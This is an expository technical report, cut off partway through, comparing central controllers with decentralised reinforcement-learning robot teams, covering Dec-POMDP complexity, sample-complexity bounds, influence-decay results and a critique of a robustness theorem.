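# Whether decentralised robot learners scale better than central controllers

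## What centralised and decentralised mean for a team of robots

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that work in the same space on a common task, such as moving stock, surveying a field or lifting an object too large for one machine. Its designers can let a single computer direct every robot, or let each robot choose its own movements from what it senses nearby. Many researchers now produce the robots' rules of behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Designers who use it also choose between one learner for the whole team and a learner inside each robot.

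A team of ten robots carrying shelves in a warehouse can serve as an example. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simulation of such a warehouse, in which robots move on a grid, bring requested shelves to a workstation and later return them to an empty place. Robots without a load can drive underneath the standing shelves, but loaded robots have to keep to the corridors. Each robot sees only the 3×3 block of cells centred on itself. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists five possible actions for each robot in the same warehouse: do nothing, go forward, rotate left, rotate right, and pick up or put down a shelf. A completed delivery earns a reward of 1.

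Under a central controller, each time step begins with every robot transmitting its nine cells to a computer. The computer adds the ten reports to its record of what the robots have seen and done, picks all ten moves together, and sends one to each robot. The robots move, the floor changes, and the cycle starts again. Suppose robot 3, carrying a shelf, enters a one-lane corridor from the north just as robot 7, also loaded, reaches the southern end. The computer has both positions, so it can make robot 7 wait.

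With decentralised execution, each robot reads its own nine cells, adds them to its own record and picks one of its five moves. All ten robots move at once, without information about the others' choices. Robots 3 and 7 now meet in the middle of the corridor, because neither can see further than one cell, and one of them needs two moves to turn round before it can drive back out. A radio may prevent this. If robot 3 broadcasts its corridor and direction on entering, robot 7 can wait outside, provided the signal arrives and robot 7's rule of behaviour takes account of it.

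That rule, which turns what a robot has observed into a move, is its policy, and it is now usually a neural network. A robot's local observation is what it can sense for itself. The state is the true condition of the whole floor, including every robot and shelf. A message is any data one robot sends to another. The return is the total reward collected over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a delivery 100 steps from now adds 0.99^100, or about 0.37, to the return instead of 1.

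### The formal model

Researchers model the decentralised case as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it and prove that in the worst case it is far harder to solve than problems with a single controller. In a Dec-POMDP, a team faces a situation that no member sees completely. At each step, every member picks an action on its own. The combined actions and chance determine the next situation. Each member then gets a partial view of the new situation, and the team gets one common reward. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the actions taken in it.

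Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the model as a list of nine items, ⟨I, S, {A_i}, T, R, {O_i}, O, H, γ⟩. For the warehouse they read as follows:

- I is the set of n = 10 robots, and S the set of possible states of the floor.
- A_i is the set of five moves open to robot i. One move for each robot makes a joint action **a**.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′.
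- R(s, **a**) is the common reward.
- O_i is the set of views that robot i can have, and O gives the probability of each combination of ten views after a given joint action and new state.
- H is the number of steps before the task ends, and γ is the discount factor.

A robot's history h_i is the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. Its local policy π_i maps h_i to one of its moves, and the ten local policies together form the joint policy. A central controller faces the same floor, moves and rewards, but uses a single policy that maps all ten histories to all ten robots' moves. Formally, the two differ only in what information each robot's move may depend on.

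The location of the computers therefore does not determine whether a system is centralised or decentralised. If ten robots could share every observation instantly, without noise or penalty, each could run an identical copy of the central policy and carry out only its own actions. Amato notes that such communication converts a Dec-POMDP into the centrally controlled problem, and that sharing all observations is then the best choice. Real radios have limited range and capacity, so the practical question is how much of the team's information reaches each robot in time.

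### Where robots learn, where they decide and what they send

Any study of a robot team can be classified by where learning happens, where decisions happen, and what the robots send each other. Four common arrangements differ on these points.

| Arrangement | Where learning happens | Where decisions happen | What travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | In one place, from the whole team's data | In one place | All observations in and all commands out, at every step |
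| Centralised training with decentralised execution | In one place, from pooled data or global information | In each robot | Training data to the centre; during work nothing, or short messages |
| Independent learners | In each robot, from its own experience | In each robot | Nothing that serves learning |
| Peer-communicating learners | In each robot, with help from nearby robots | In each robot | Data, values or policies, from neighbour to neighbour |

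*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a central controller in which one network takes the joint history of all agents as input and outputs a separate set of action probabilities for each agent.

Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common arrangement in the research literature, according to Amato. *CHORUS* (Doshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is an example with real robots. Human operators steered two or three mobile robots through joint tasks such as lifting a laundry basket. The researchers pooled the recordings from all the robots and used them to adapt one large pretrained network that maps camera images and a written prompt to movements. Each robot then ran its own copy of the network on its own observations, with a prompt naming its type and role, and sent nothing to its teammates.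 The robots learned by imitation, without rewards, but the three questions still apply. A success of this kind is evidence for deciding locally, but it doesn't show whether robots can learn separately, because all the learning used pooled data.

Independent learners learn separately. In the simplest version, independent Q-learning, robot i keeps an estimate Q_i(h_i, a_i) of the expected return from making move a_i after history h_i. After each step, it shifts that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of its best next move. The robot treats its nine teammates as part of the environment, which makes the method easy to run but unstable, because the teammates keep changing their own policies.

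Peer-communicating learners add a correction from the neighbours. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, review a method called QD-learning, whose update has the form

Q_i ← Q_i + α × (correction from own experience) − β × Σ_j (Q_i − Q_j),

where the sum runs over the robots j currently within communication range, and α and β set the size of the two corrections. If a robot values a move at 0.8 while two neighbours value it at 0.5 and 0.6, then with β = 0.1 their part of the update lowers its estimate by 0.05. Other methods send other things. In the work of Benjamin and Abate (2023), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, agents pass whole policies to their neighbours, so that policies that seem to do better spread through the population. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative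 Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) adds a procedure by which agents estimate the whole team's average reward from local exchanges.

Researchers' labels for their own systems are a poor guide to these answers. Benjamin and Abate compare their method with a "centralised" one in which a central learner works out a policy and sends it to all the agents, but each agent still acts on its own state. This is centralised training with decentralised execution, so the comparison doesn't show how their method performs against a central controller. The name of Independent PPO, a widely used method, suggests separate learners, but its standard implementations use weight sharing, meaning that all agents run and update the same network, and Amato counts that as centralised training. Zhang and colleagues describe networked agents as deciding from local information, yet their formal definition keeps only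 the rewards local and lets every agent observe the full state, which is much more than the nine cells a robot in the warehouse can see.

### Counting joint actions

The usual argument against central controllers is that the number of possible joint moves grows exponentially as robots are added. If each robot has five moves, two robots have 25 combinations and ten have 5^10 = 9,765,625. Amato writes that the action and observation spaces of central methods grow exponentially with the number of agents. Wang, Damani and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams*, call central learners "severely limited in scalability" for the same reason.

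A controller that stores a value for every joint action is unworkable for large teams because there are too many joint actions. *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019) makes this point about a standard value network, which has one output node for each joint action. Such a network would need nearly ten million outputs for ten robots and about 8 × 10^69 for a hundred.

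But a central network can avoid listing the combinations by using a separate group of outputs for each robot. For ten robots, it can have ten groups of five outputs, where each group gives the probabilities of one robot's moves. That makes 50 outputs for ten robots and 500 for a hundred. *Collaboration of AI Agents via Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the general reduction, from |A|^n to n|A| outputs for n agents with |A| actions each, but warns that the method may still be impractical for large numbers of agents. The input also grows in proportion to the number of robots, so ten views of nine cells make 90 cells. Doshi and colleagues criticise central policies for scaling poorly, yet in their own comparison the central network's input only doubles for two robots and triples for three. Training a separate network for every robot also takes more parameters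 as the team grows, from 3 billion for one robot to 6 billion for two and 9 billion for three.

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* shows that a controller with separate outputs, which chooses each component of an action independently, can represent only some of the random policies available to a joint controller. Suppose robots 3 and 7 reach a crossing where either may go first, and the controller decides at random. A joint coin toss always sends exactly one robot, but two separate tosses send both or neither half the time. A fixed rule such as "robot 3 goes first" avoids this problem, and ten separate outputs can express it. The restriction therefore matters mostly while the controller is still learning and has to try moves at random.

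Choosing the moves one after another solves this problem too. Amato describes the Multi-Agent Transformer, a network that picks each agent's action based on the actions it has already picked. For the ten robots, this means ten successive choices among five options, so the network considers 50 options in all and can still coordinate its random choices. The explosion in joint actions makes the joint table impractical, but experiments are needed to show whether a central network that avoids the table learns well, and how quickly.

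### Four meanings of "scale"

Part of the disagreement about scaling comes from using the word in different senses. It can refer to the computation each decision takes, which is what the joint-action count describes. With local observations, the computation per robot stays constant as the team grows. With a central network, computation increases with team size, and the controller also has to wait for the slowest radio link before it can decide.

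The experience a team needs to learn is a separate quantity, which can be measured as the number of simulated steps before the team reaches a given return. A design can take little computation to run and still be slow to train. When ten robots share one reward, a single delivery gives all of them the same signal, although nine may have had no part in it, so the learning algorithm needs many more deliveries to work out which moves helped. Wang and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

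Then there is performance as robots are added. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, distinguish linear growth, saturation at a ceiling, and retrograde scaling, in which performance passes a peak and then declines. For the retrograde case they use a formula from computing, in which the output of n robots is

C(n) = n / (1 + α(n − 1) + βn(n − 1)).

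Here α stands for competition over shared resources and β for the overhead of coordination. Because the β term grows with the square of the team size, adding robots eventually reduces performance whenever β is above zero. Performance peaks at n = √((1 − α)/β), which is about 97 robots when α = 0.05 and β = 0.0001.

In *Swarm Performance Indicators*, Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) measured such a curve for a simulated warehouse swarm with no central control. The robots searched a floor of 10 by 10 metres by random walk and used short messages from neighbours to find the delivery area. In 500 seconds, 5 robots delivered 9 items, 10 delivered 18, 60 delivered 65 and 100 delivered 74, but 150 delivered only 69. Deliveries per robot fell from 1.8 to 0.46, so crowding evidently affects decentralised teams too. Floor space matters here as much as the number of robots, and a comparison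 between two kinds of control means little if one of them had more room. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) recommends considering the density of robots alongside the size of the team.

Zero-shot scaling is the use of a policy on a larger team than it was trained on, without retraining. Local policies have an advantage here because a robot that observes nine cells needs no new inputs when an eleventh robot joins. A central network with ten groups of outputs has none for the new robot unless its designer planned for one. Even if a policy runs on a larger team, it may perform badly. Milner and colleagues' swarm used the same rules at every size, with constant computation per robot, but delivered less with 150 robots than with 100.

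### Modularity, robustness and scalability as testable claims

Advocates of decentralisation say it makes a team more modular, more robust and easier to scale. Milner and colleagues complain that swarm researchers tend to assume robustness and scalability without testing them, and propose measurements that could disprove either claim.

Modularity means that a designer can add, remove or replace one robot without changing the rest. Doshi and colleagues argue that the amount each robot has to process stays constant as the team grows, that robots with different control frequencies can each run at their own pace, and that small delays between teammates do little harm. Evidence that changing one robot forces changes in the others would count against the claim of modularity. CHORUS may have this problem, because its robots all run one set of weights adapted to recordings of particular teams, so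 a new type of robot would probably need fresh recordings and another round of central training.

The robustness argument for decentralised control is that a central controller is a single point of failure. Zhang and colleagues write that the whole system fails if the controller malfunctions, and that the controller concentrates communication in one place and is a target for attack. Benjamin and Abate give the example of a city whose autonomous vehicles all stop because one server has crashed. Both arguments concern the loss of the controller, which a backup computer might also prevent. Neither argument covers the failure of a robot, which can block its working teammates under either kind of control if it stops in a corridor.

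Milner and colleagues' measures address this second danger. They call a team robust to a given type of fault if the percentage of performance lost is smaller than the percentage of robots lost. Suppose ten robots deliver 100 shelves an hour, one breaks down in an aisle, and deliveries drop to 85. The team has lost 10% of its robots and 15% of its output, so it is not robust to that fault. They measure fault tolerance separately, by comparing the 85 with what nine working robots would deliver on a clear floor. If that figure is 92, the broken robot reduces deliveries by seven an hour in addition to the loss of its own work. Each type of fault needs its own test, because a robot with a dead motor affects the team differently from one with a dead radio.

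Wang and colleagues argue that independent learners can grow to considerably larger teams than central ones, because nobody has to gather the team's data in one place. They concede that adding learners also makes each one's environment less stable. Milner and colleagues measure scalability as the percentage change in performance divided by the percentage change in the number of robots, and they count any value above zero as scalable. In their swarm, the step from 5 to 10 robots scores 1, and the step from 100 to 150 scores about −0.14. Their threshold is generous, since the step from 60 to 100 robots scores about 0.2 and so counts as scalable, although two-thirds more robots brought only 14% more deliveries.

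Tests of this sort are also limited as a guide to which kind of control to choose, because they compare a swarm only with itself. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015), researchers removed floating robots during a monitoring task and ran the same controller on groups of four to eight, which performed similarly. These are direct tests on physical machines, though over a modest range of sizes. Showing that decentralised teams scale *better* would also require running the same robots under a central controller, on the same task, with the same space and the same faults.

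## What the mathematics says about adding robots

A central controller that receives every observation instantly can always match the best decentralised team, because it can run each robot's local policy itself and send out the chosen moves. Proofs in favour of decentralisation therefore concern how much computation or experience a team needs to find good policies, and how little return it loses by using local ones. The best-known theorem about computation is unfavourable to decentralised teams.

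### Two robots with separate information

Bernstein and colleagues study planning, in which a designer has a complete model of the task and works out the policies before the robots start. They ask whether policies exist that earn an expected total reward of at least K within a given number of steps that is smaller than the number of states.

If one controller sees the whole state, a computer can solve the planning problem in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. If the controller sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For two robots with separate observations, it is NEXP-complete, or as hard as any problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved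 that some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-time solution, so the two-robot problem has none either. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

The difficulty is that neither robot knows what the other has observed. If a robot receives one of two observations at each of ten steps, it can end up with any of 2^10 = 1,024 histories, and its policy is a table that gives a move for each. A single controller needs the same kind of table, but it can turn each history into a set of probabilities over states and find the best move for each history separately. Robot 3 can't do this, because its best move after a given history depends on what robot 7 will do after every history that robot 7 might have had. Robot 7's best moves depend in turn on robot 3's whole table, so the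 planner has to choose the two tables together.

Bernstein and colleagues give a short version of the proof, which turns this into a puzzle about covering an n × n board with square tiles. Only certain types of tile may lie side by side or one above the other. A board with 1,024 squares on each side has over a million squares, although its size takes only about ten binary digits to write down. The environment picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time over 40 steps, and reveals one to each robot. Each robot then names a tile type for its square. If both robots received the same square, they must name the same type. If their squares are neighbours, the two types must be compatible. The pair earns 0 if the answers follow these rules and −1 if they don't.

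Neither robot knows which square the other received, so they can average 0 only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the entire board. A central controller would see both squares and could look up any compatible pair without solving the puzzle.

In this theorem, the full jump in difficulty occurs with two robots and results from their having separate information, not from adding more robots. The theorem is also weaker support for central control of large fleets than it may seem, because "polynomial" refers to the number of states. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells have about 6 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so exact planning is infeasible even for a fully informed controller.

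### Tasks with more structure

Most robot tasks are simpler than the tile puzzle. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, sort decentralised problems into classes ranging in complexity from NEXP down to P. In their running example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but can't see the other, and a move sometimes fails, leaving the robot in place.

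The meeting problem is easier because one robot's movement doesn't affect where the other ends up, and one robot's readings don't depend on what the other does. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if the two robots' observations together also determine the state, each robot can ignore its past and choose its actions using only its present position and the time. On a 10 × 10 grid with 20 steps, such a policy needs a table of 2,000 entries. A policy based on the robot's full history might need an entry for each of up to 5^20, or about 10^14, paths. Goldman and Zilberstein also give algorithms that find the best policies in polynomial time for some tasks of this type in which the team has to reach a goal.

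The warehouse lacks the first property whenever two robots need the same corridor. Goldman and Zilberstein illustrate a violation with two robots pushing on either side of an obstacle, where the result for one depends on what the other does.

Letting robots send radio messages leaves the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class of problem that Goldman and Zilberstein study. Their model can attach a penalty to each message, and in some tasks the penalty may be so high that the robots do best by sending none, which leaves the original problem. They also report an earlier proof that finding a nearly optimal policy is just as hard in general. Approximation takes little computation when the task has some further structure, such as robots that affect only their neighbours.

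### The moving target

Learning adds a difficulty that planning doesn't have, called non-stationarity. An independent learner's teammates keep changing their policies, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this undermines most single-agent reinforcement learning theory, which assumes an environment with fixed rules.

Suppose robots 3 and 7 repeatedly meet at a crossing, and the team gets a reward of 1 if exactly one of them goes. While robot 7 waits nine times in ten, the team's average reward is 0.9 if robot 3 goes and 0.1 if it waits. If robot 7 learns to go nine times in ten, these values swap, although the crossing hasn't changed. Robot 3's stored experience would now lead it to the wrong move. The robots may also simultaneously learn to go, block each other for a while, and then both learn to wait.

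In symbols, the probability that robot i's move a_i leads from state s to state s′ is

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ P(s′ | s, **a**) × Π_{j≠i} π_j(a_j | s),

where the sum runs over the other robots' possible moves. The policies π_j are inside the formula, so every update by a teammate changes the rules that robot i is trying to learn. A central learner avoids this by treating the team as one decision-maker. Some peer-communicating methods come with convergence proofs, though under restrictive assumptions.

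There is one setting in which learning separately does no extra harm. Zhao, Rantala and colleagues, in *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning*, compare a single learner with a team of learners that all use policy gradients. A policy-gradient method tries out moves at random and then shifts the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected return. For a central controller that direction is

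∇J = E[∇ log π(**a** | s) × A(s, **a**)],

where the advantage A measures how much better the joint action turned out than the controller expected.

Zhao and colleagues make four assumptions. Every robot sees the full state. The central policy is a product of one policy per robot, π(**a** | s) = π_1(a_1 | s) × … × π_n(a_n | s). The separate learners use policies of the same form. All robots receive the same reward and estimate the advantage in the same way. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only one term of that sum contains robot i's parameters. The central gradient for those parameters is therefore

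E[∇ log π_i(a_i | s) × A(s, **a**)],

which is exactly what robot i would compute for itself.

Suppose robot 3 goes at the crossing with probability 0.6 and robot 7 with probability 0.5, and each probability is set by one parameter through an S-shaped logistic curve. The gradient is 0 for robot 3 and −0.05 for robot 7, so robot 7 should wait slightly more often. A central learner with a separate output for each robot makes the same adjustment as two separate learners. The idea predates this paper. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, credit *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* with showing that policy-gradient learning from a global reward splits into one problem per agent.

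Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two approaches differ in how much each robot observes. This holds under their assumptions, but those exclude some central controllers and some independent learners. Their analysis covers only product policies, and a central controller that picks moves one after another, each depending on the last, doesn't have one. It also gives each robot separate parameters, but in many central networks the robots' outputs share hidden layers, so a single training step changes several robots' behaviour. Finally, the gradient is an average over the team's current behaviour, whereas independent Q-learning builds its estimates partly from what teammates did in the past, so the moving target still affects it.

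### Fewer trials for a weaker goal

Another way to deal with changing teammates is to use a learning rule that makes no assumptions about them. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) builds one from adversarial bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among a few options. Over time, such an algorithm is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best single option would have done, for any sequence of payoffs, even one picked by an opponent. The guarantee therefore covers a robot whose teammates keep changing their policies, because the robot can treat the results of those changes as another sequence of payoffs.

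In V-learning, each robot runs a separate bandit algorithm for every state and time step. The robot also estimates each state's value, V(s). After each visit, it moves that estimate towards the sum of the reward received, the value of the next state, and a bonus that is larger for rarely visited states. V-learning stores one value per state and step, whereas Q-learning for a team would store one for every state and joint action. The robots exchange no information while they learn.

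Ignoring logarithmic factors, Jin and colleagues prove that the robots need on the order of

H^5 × S × A / ε²

episodes. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, ε the permitted error, and A the largest number of actions open to any one robot. The best earlier guarantee of this kind used a central algorithm and contained the product of all the robots' action counts. With five moves each, ten robots contribute a factor of 5 to the new bound and 9,765,625 to the old one.

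However, S is still the number of states of the whole team, and every robot has to observe the team's current state. The formula still includes the 6 × 10^19 arrangements of ten robots on 100 cells. Jin and colleagues removed the exponential growth in actions, and they excluded robots with partial views from their work.

V-learning also aims for less than the best team policy. It finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint policy from which no robot can gain by switching to another policy while the rest carry on. Suppose two robots must push a box along the same route. They earn 10 if both choose the short route, 5 if both choose the long one, and 0 if they disagree. Always taking the long route is an equilibrium, and so satisfies the theorem, because a robot that switched alone would earn nothing. The theorem is also satisfied if each robot independently chooses the short route one time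 in three, which earns 3.3 on average.

The weaker goal makes the saving possible. If ten robots earn 1 for a single combination out of the 9,765,625 and 0 for all others, any learner, central or not, has to try about half of them on average before it finds the right one. Nearly every other combination is an equilibrium, since no robot can raise the reward alone. A central learner needs many more episodes in the worst case, but its guarantee is for the team optimum, so the two bounds don't show that separate learners reach the same result faster.

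Running the finished policies also requires a little central help. The robots receive a shared random seed at the start of each episode to coordinate their random choices, then act without further messages.

### One reward for the team or one for each robot

Learning in large teams is difficult partly because of the reward. Bagnell and Ng ask how many trials a team needs if the learning algorithm sees only the average reward of all n robots. Their simple test case has one state and one time step, and each robot has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The algorithm has to learn which action is worth 1 for each robot.

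They prove that for some assignment of right actions, any algorithm that comes within 0.05 of the best average needs at least

m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials. The argument works by counting. The average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records, and the algorithm can end with at most that many different policies. A policy fixed in advance is nearly right for a random assignment with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n. Unless m grows almost in proportion to n, there are too few possible policies for one of them to be good.

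Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights, which they say might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. Their formula gives a minimum of about 2,780 days. For robots, the minimum is 47 trials for a team of 1,000, 7 for a team of 100, and less than one for a team of ten, so the theorem does not constrain teams of the size used in most robot experiments. Real algorithms may need far more experience than this lower bound.

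If each robot observes its own reward in the same test case, one trial is enough, because if a robot's first action earns 0, the second must be right. For longer tasks in which robots affect only their neighbours, Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials can grow with the logarithm of the team size. The algorithm estimates a small table for each robot of how its next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' states. Adding robots adds tables that might contain an error, but guarding against that takes only slightly more data. For example, with ten local states, five actions, neighbourhoods of four and a permitted error of 0.1, each table entry needs about 3,960 observations for ten robots and 4,880 for a thousand.

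This result requires that the designer know which robots affect which others, and that the robots explore in a way that visits every local situation often enough. Such exploration takes longer when robots have more neighbours. If each neighbour can be in ten equally likely states, every additional neighbour makes a given local situation ten times rarer.

The theorem is also weaker evidence for decentralised learning than the paper's title suggests. The algorithm pools the local data from all the robots into one model and solves that model offline, which this report counts as centralised training. Bagnell and Ng admit that this takes a lot of computation. The gain comes from splitting up the reward, and a central learner that received ten separate rewards would benefit just as much.

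Bagnell and Ng report one experiment in which agents learned from neighbourhood rewards with a policy-gradient method. The task was to keep a ring of computers running when each machine was more likely to fail if its neighbour had failed. The local version needed about the same number of examples at every size they tried, up to more than 100 agents, while the number needed with a global reward grew roughly in proportion to the size of the ring. But Bagnell and Ng warn that the local version isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for the team. For example, a warehouse robot rewarded only for its own deliveries might block a corridor that three others needed. And when two robots lift one laundry basket together, there is no obvious way to divide the reward between them.

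### How far one robot's influence reaches

If robots affect only their neighbours, a robot might be able to ignore distant teammates while it learns. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, prove how much it can lose by doing so. In their model, the robots are points in a fixed network. Each robot's next state depends on its own action, its current state and the current states of its direct neighbours. It chooses its action based on its own state, and the team's reward is the average of the robots' individual rewards.

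Let Q_i be the return that robot i expects for itself, given the states and actions of the whole team. Now change the states and actions of every robot more than k links away, and leave all policies as they are. Influence travels one link per step, so nothing that robot i experiences can differ during steps 0 to k. From step k + 1 onwards its reward might differ by as much as the maximum reward r at each step, but discounting has already shrunk those rewards. Adding them up gives

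|change in Q_i| ≤ rγ^(k+1) + rγ^(k+2) + … = c × ρ^(k+1), with c = r/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ.

The limit falls exponentially with distance and doesn't depend on the size of the team. With rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, c is 10, the highest return a robot can get.

| Links k | Largest possible change in one robot's return (maximum 10) | Robots within k links, in a line | Robots within k links, on a square grid |
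|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 21 | 221 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 101 | 5,101 |

Qu and colleagues use the result to build a learning method. Each robot estimates its return using only the states and actions within k links, and adjusts its policy using its neighbours' estimates. It has to communicate with every robot in that neighbourhood during training, but with none afterwards. The difficulty of learning depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood, so making a line of robots longer doesn't make learning harder for each one.

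The guarantee is loose even when the tables are very large. If each robot has only two states and two actions, a line with k = 2 needs a table of 4^5 = 1,024 entries per robot, and the error may be as large as 7.3 out of 10. With k = 10, the table has 4^21, or about 4 trillion, entries, and the possible error is still 3.1. With k = 0, the method becomes independent learning, and the error may be as large as 9. The guarantee is weaker still when future rewards are discounted less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value used earlier for the warehouse, the possible error falls below 1% of the maximum only at 458 links, and few fleets are that many links across.

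These are worst cases, and the errors in real systems may be much smaller. Qu and colleagues prove a tighter bound for systems in which the effect of the starting conditions fades quickly, whatever policies the robots use. If that effect halves at every step, for instance, the possible error at k = 2 drops from 7.3 to about 0.3. The effect fades much more slowly in a system where a jam takes an hour to clear.

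The guarantee that influence fades with distance also depends on discounting. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) treats robots that maximise their long-run average reward, where a delivery next week counts as much as one today. Influence is then guaranteed to fade only under a condition on how the robots interact, although it did fade in many randomly generated examples. Warehouse operators care about throughput, which is closer to a long-run average than to a discounted sum.

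Qu and colleagues prove that the method gets close to a stationary point, where small changes to the policies no longer help. Policies at that point may perform much worse than the best set of local policies, and fall even further short of what a central controller could do. Qu and colleagues also assume, as Bagnell and Ng do, that the robots visit every local situation often enough.

### Robots that move

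A fixed network suits traffic lights better than vehicles, whose neighbours change as they drive. DeWeese and Qu (2024), in *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, model robots that affect each other's rewards only within a distance R, for instance by colliding, and that can see and communicate with each other within a larger distance V. Each robot moves at most one unit per step, so two robots V apart need at least (V − R)/2 steps before they can affect each other's rewards, and by then discounting has reduced the weight of those rewards.

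DeWeese and Qu give three policies whose return approaches that of a fully informed team exponentially fast as V grows. They also prove that, up to constant factors, no policy can guarantee a smaller loss across all such tasks.

When robots can see only a short distance, the guarantee is weak, and the policies often failed in simulation. The robots got stuck jittering because they kept no record of teammates that had moved out of range. In *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, DeWeese and Qu (2025) let each robot keep an estimate of where its unseen teammates are. This can stop the jitter, and under certain conditions one of the new policies does as well as a fully informed team, but the general guarantee stays the same.

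DeWeese and Qu use "local" broadly. Robots within range pass messages along, so a chain of robots forms one group that chooses its moves jointly, in effect with its own central controller. For five robots on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 cells with a viewing distance of 5, the whole team has 10^30 possible arrangements, while by their count the groups have at most about 4 × 10^19. They acknowledge that this count still grows exponentially with the number of robots. With 100 robots, a single chain could stretch across almost the entire floor, and the count for groups would be nearly as large as the count for the whole team. Their simulation of 100 robots worked because the groups stayed small most of the time and simple rules of thumb took over when they didn't.

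### A robustness theorem with a gap

Zhao and colleagues use the decay result to argue that robots with local observations are more robust than a centrally controlled team. They compare two starting conditions that are identical within k links of some robot i and different further away, with every robot following the same fixed local policy in both cases. According to their theorem, the team's average return differs between the two by at most cρ^(k+1)/(1 − γ), though their proof gives the smaller bound cρ^(k+1).

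Neither figure is correct. The proof first shows that robot i's return changes by at most cρ^(k+1), which follows from Qu and colleagues' argument. It then applies the same bound to all n robots and takes the average. But robots near or inside the disturbance are not k links away, so the bound doesn't hold for them.

A simple example shows how far off the result can be. In it, 1,000 robots stand in a line and have no effect on each other. Each robot's battery stays either charged or empty, and the robot earns 1 per step if it is charged. Robot 500 and the 50 robots on either side of it are charged in both of the cases compared. The other 899 are charged in the first case and empty in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average return is 10 in the first case and 1.01 in the second, a difference of 8.99. For k = 50, the theorem allows a difference of at most 0.46, and the proof allows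 at most 0.05.

The argument can be repaired by giving each robot a limit that fits its own distance. If robot j is d_j links from the nearest disturbed robot, its return changes by at most cρ^(d_j), and the team average by at most

(c/n) × Σ_j ρ^(d_j).

This limit is 0.19 out of 10 for one disturbed robot in the middle of a line of 1,000, but 7.8 in a line of ten, which is too high to guarantee much. If the 1,000 robots form a square grid instead, the limit is about 2.4, because more of them are close to a disturbed robot in the middle. Bagnell and Ng had already used a sound version of this step for tasks with a fixed number of steps T. They divide by n only after counting how many robots a single change can reach in that time. For ten steps on the same line of 1,000, their formula gives 0.21.

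The repaired bound supports part of the case for local policies. A central controller that reads every robot's state may respond to one odd reading by changing all the robots' moves at the next step, whereas with local policies the effect has to spread from neighbour to neighbour. But the bound only limits how much the return changes, and a stable return can still be low, as it is for a team that never delivers anything. A central controller might also lose less return by sending other robots to cover for a disturbed one, even though this changes many moves at once.

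A breakdown also differs from the event in the theorem, where every robot keeps following its policy after an unusual start. A robot with a failed motor departs from its policy at every later step, and if it has stopped in a corridor, it causes trouble for as long as it stays there. Zhao and colleagues disabled the arm of a real robot in their experiments, but their theorem doesn't predict the result.

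## Simulations of robots learning alone, from peers or from a centre

Several research groups have simulated teams in which every robot chooses its own moves, varying only where its policy comes from. A robot may learn its policy alone, learn it with help from its neighbours, or receive a finished one from a central learner. Because the robots always control themselves, these comparisons can test whether a team needs a central learner but not whether it needs a central controller.

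### Averaging value estimates

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) introduced networked actor-critic learning in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*. An actor-critic method trains a policy, called the actor, and a critic that estimates how good each action is. It uses the critic's estimates to correct the actor. In the networked version, each robot has its own actor and critic and receives only its own reward, but the team aims to maximise the long-run average reward of all the robots.

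At each step, robot i compares what happened with what its critic predicted:

δ_i = r_i − m_i + Q(s′, **a**′; w_i) − Q(s, **a**; w_i),

where r_i is its reward, m_i the running average of its past rewards, and w_i the critic's parameters. It then makes three changes:

- It corrects its critic: w̃_i = w_i + β δ_i ∇Q(s, **a**; w_i).
- It adjusts its policy's parameters in the direction A_i ∇log π_i(a_i | s), where A_i measures how much better its move was, according to its critic, than its average move would have been.
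- It replaces its critic with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' corrected critics: w_i ← Σ_j c_ij w̃_j, with weights that add up to 1.

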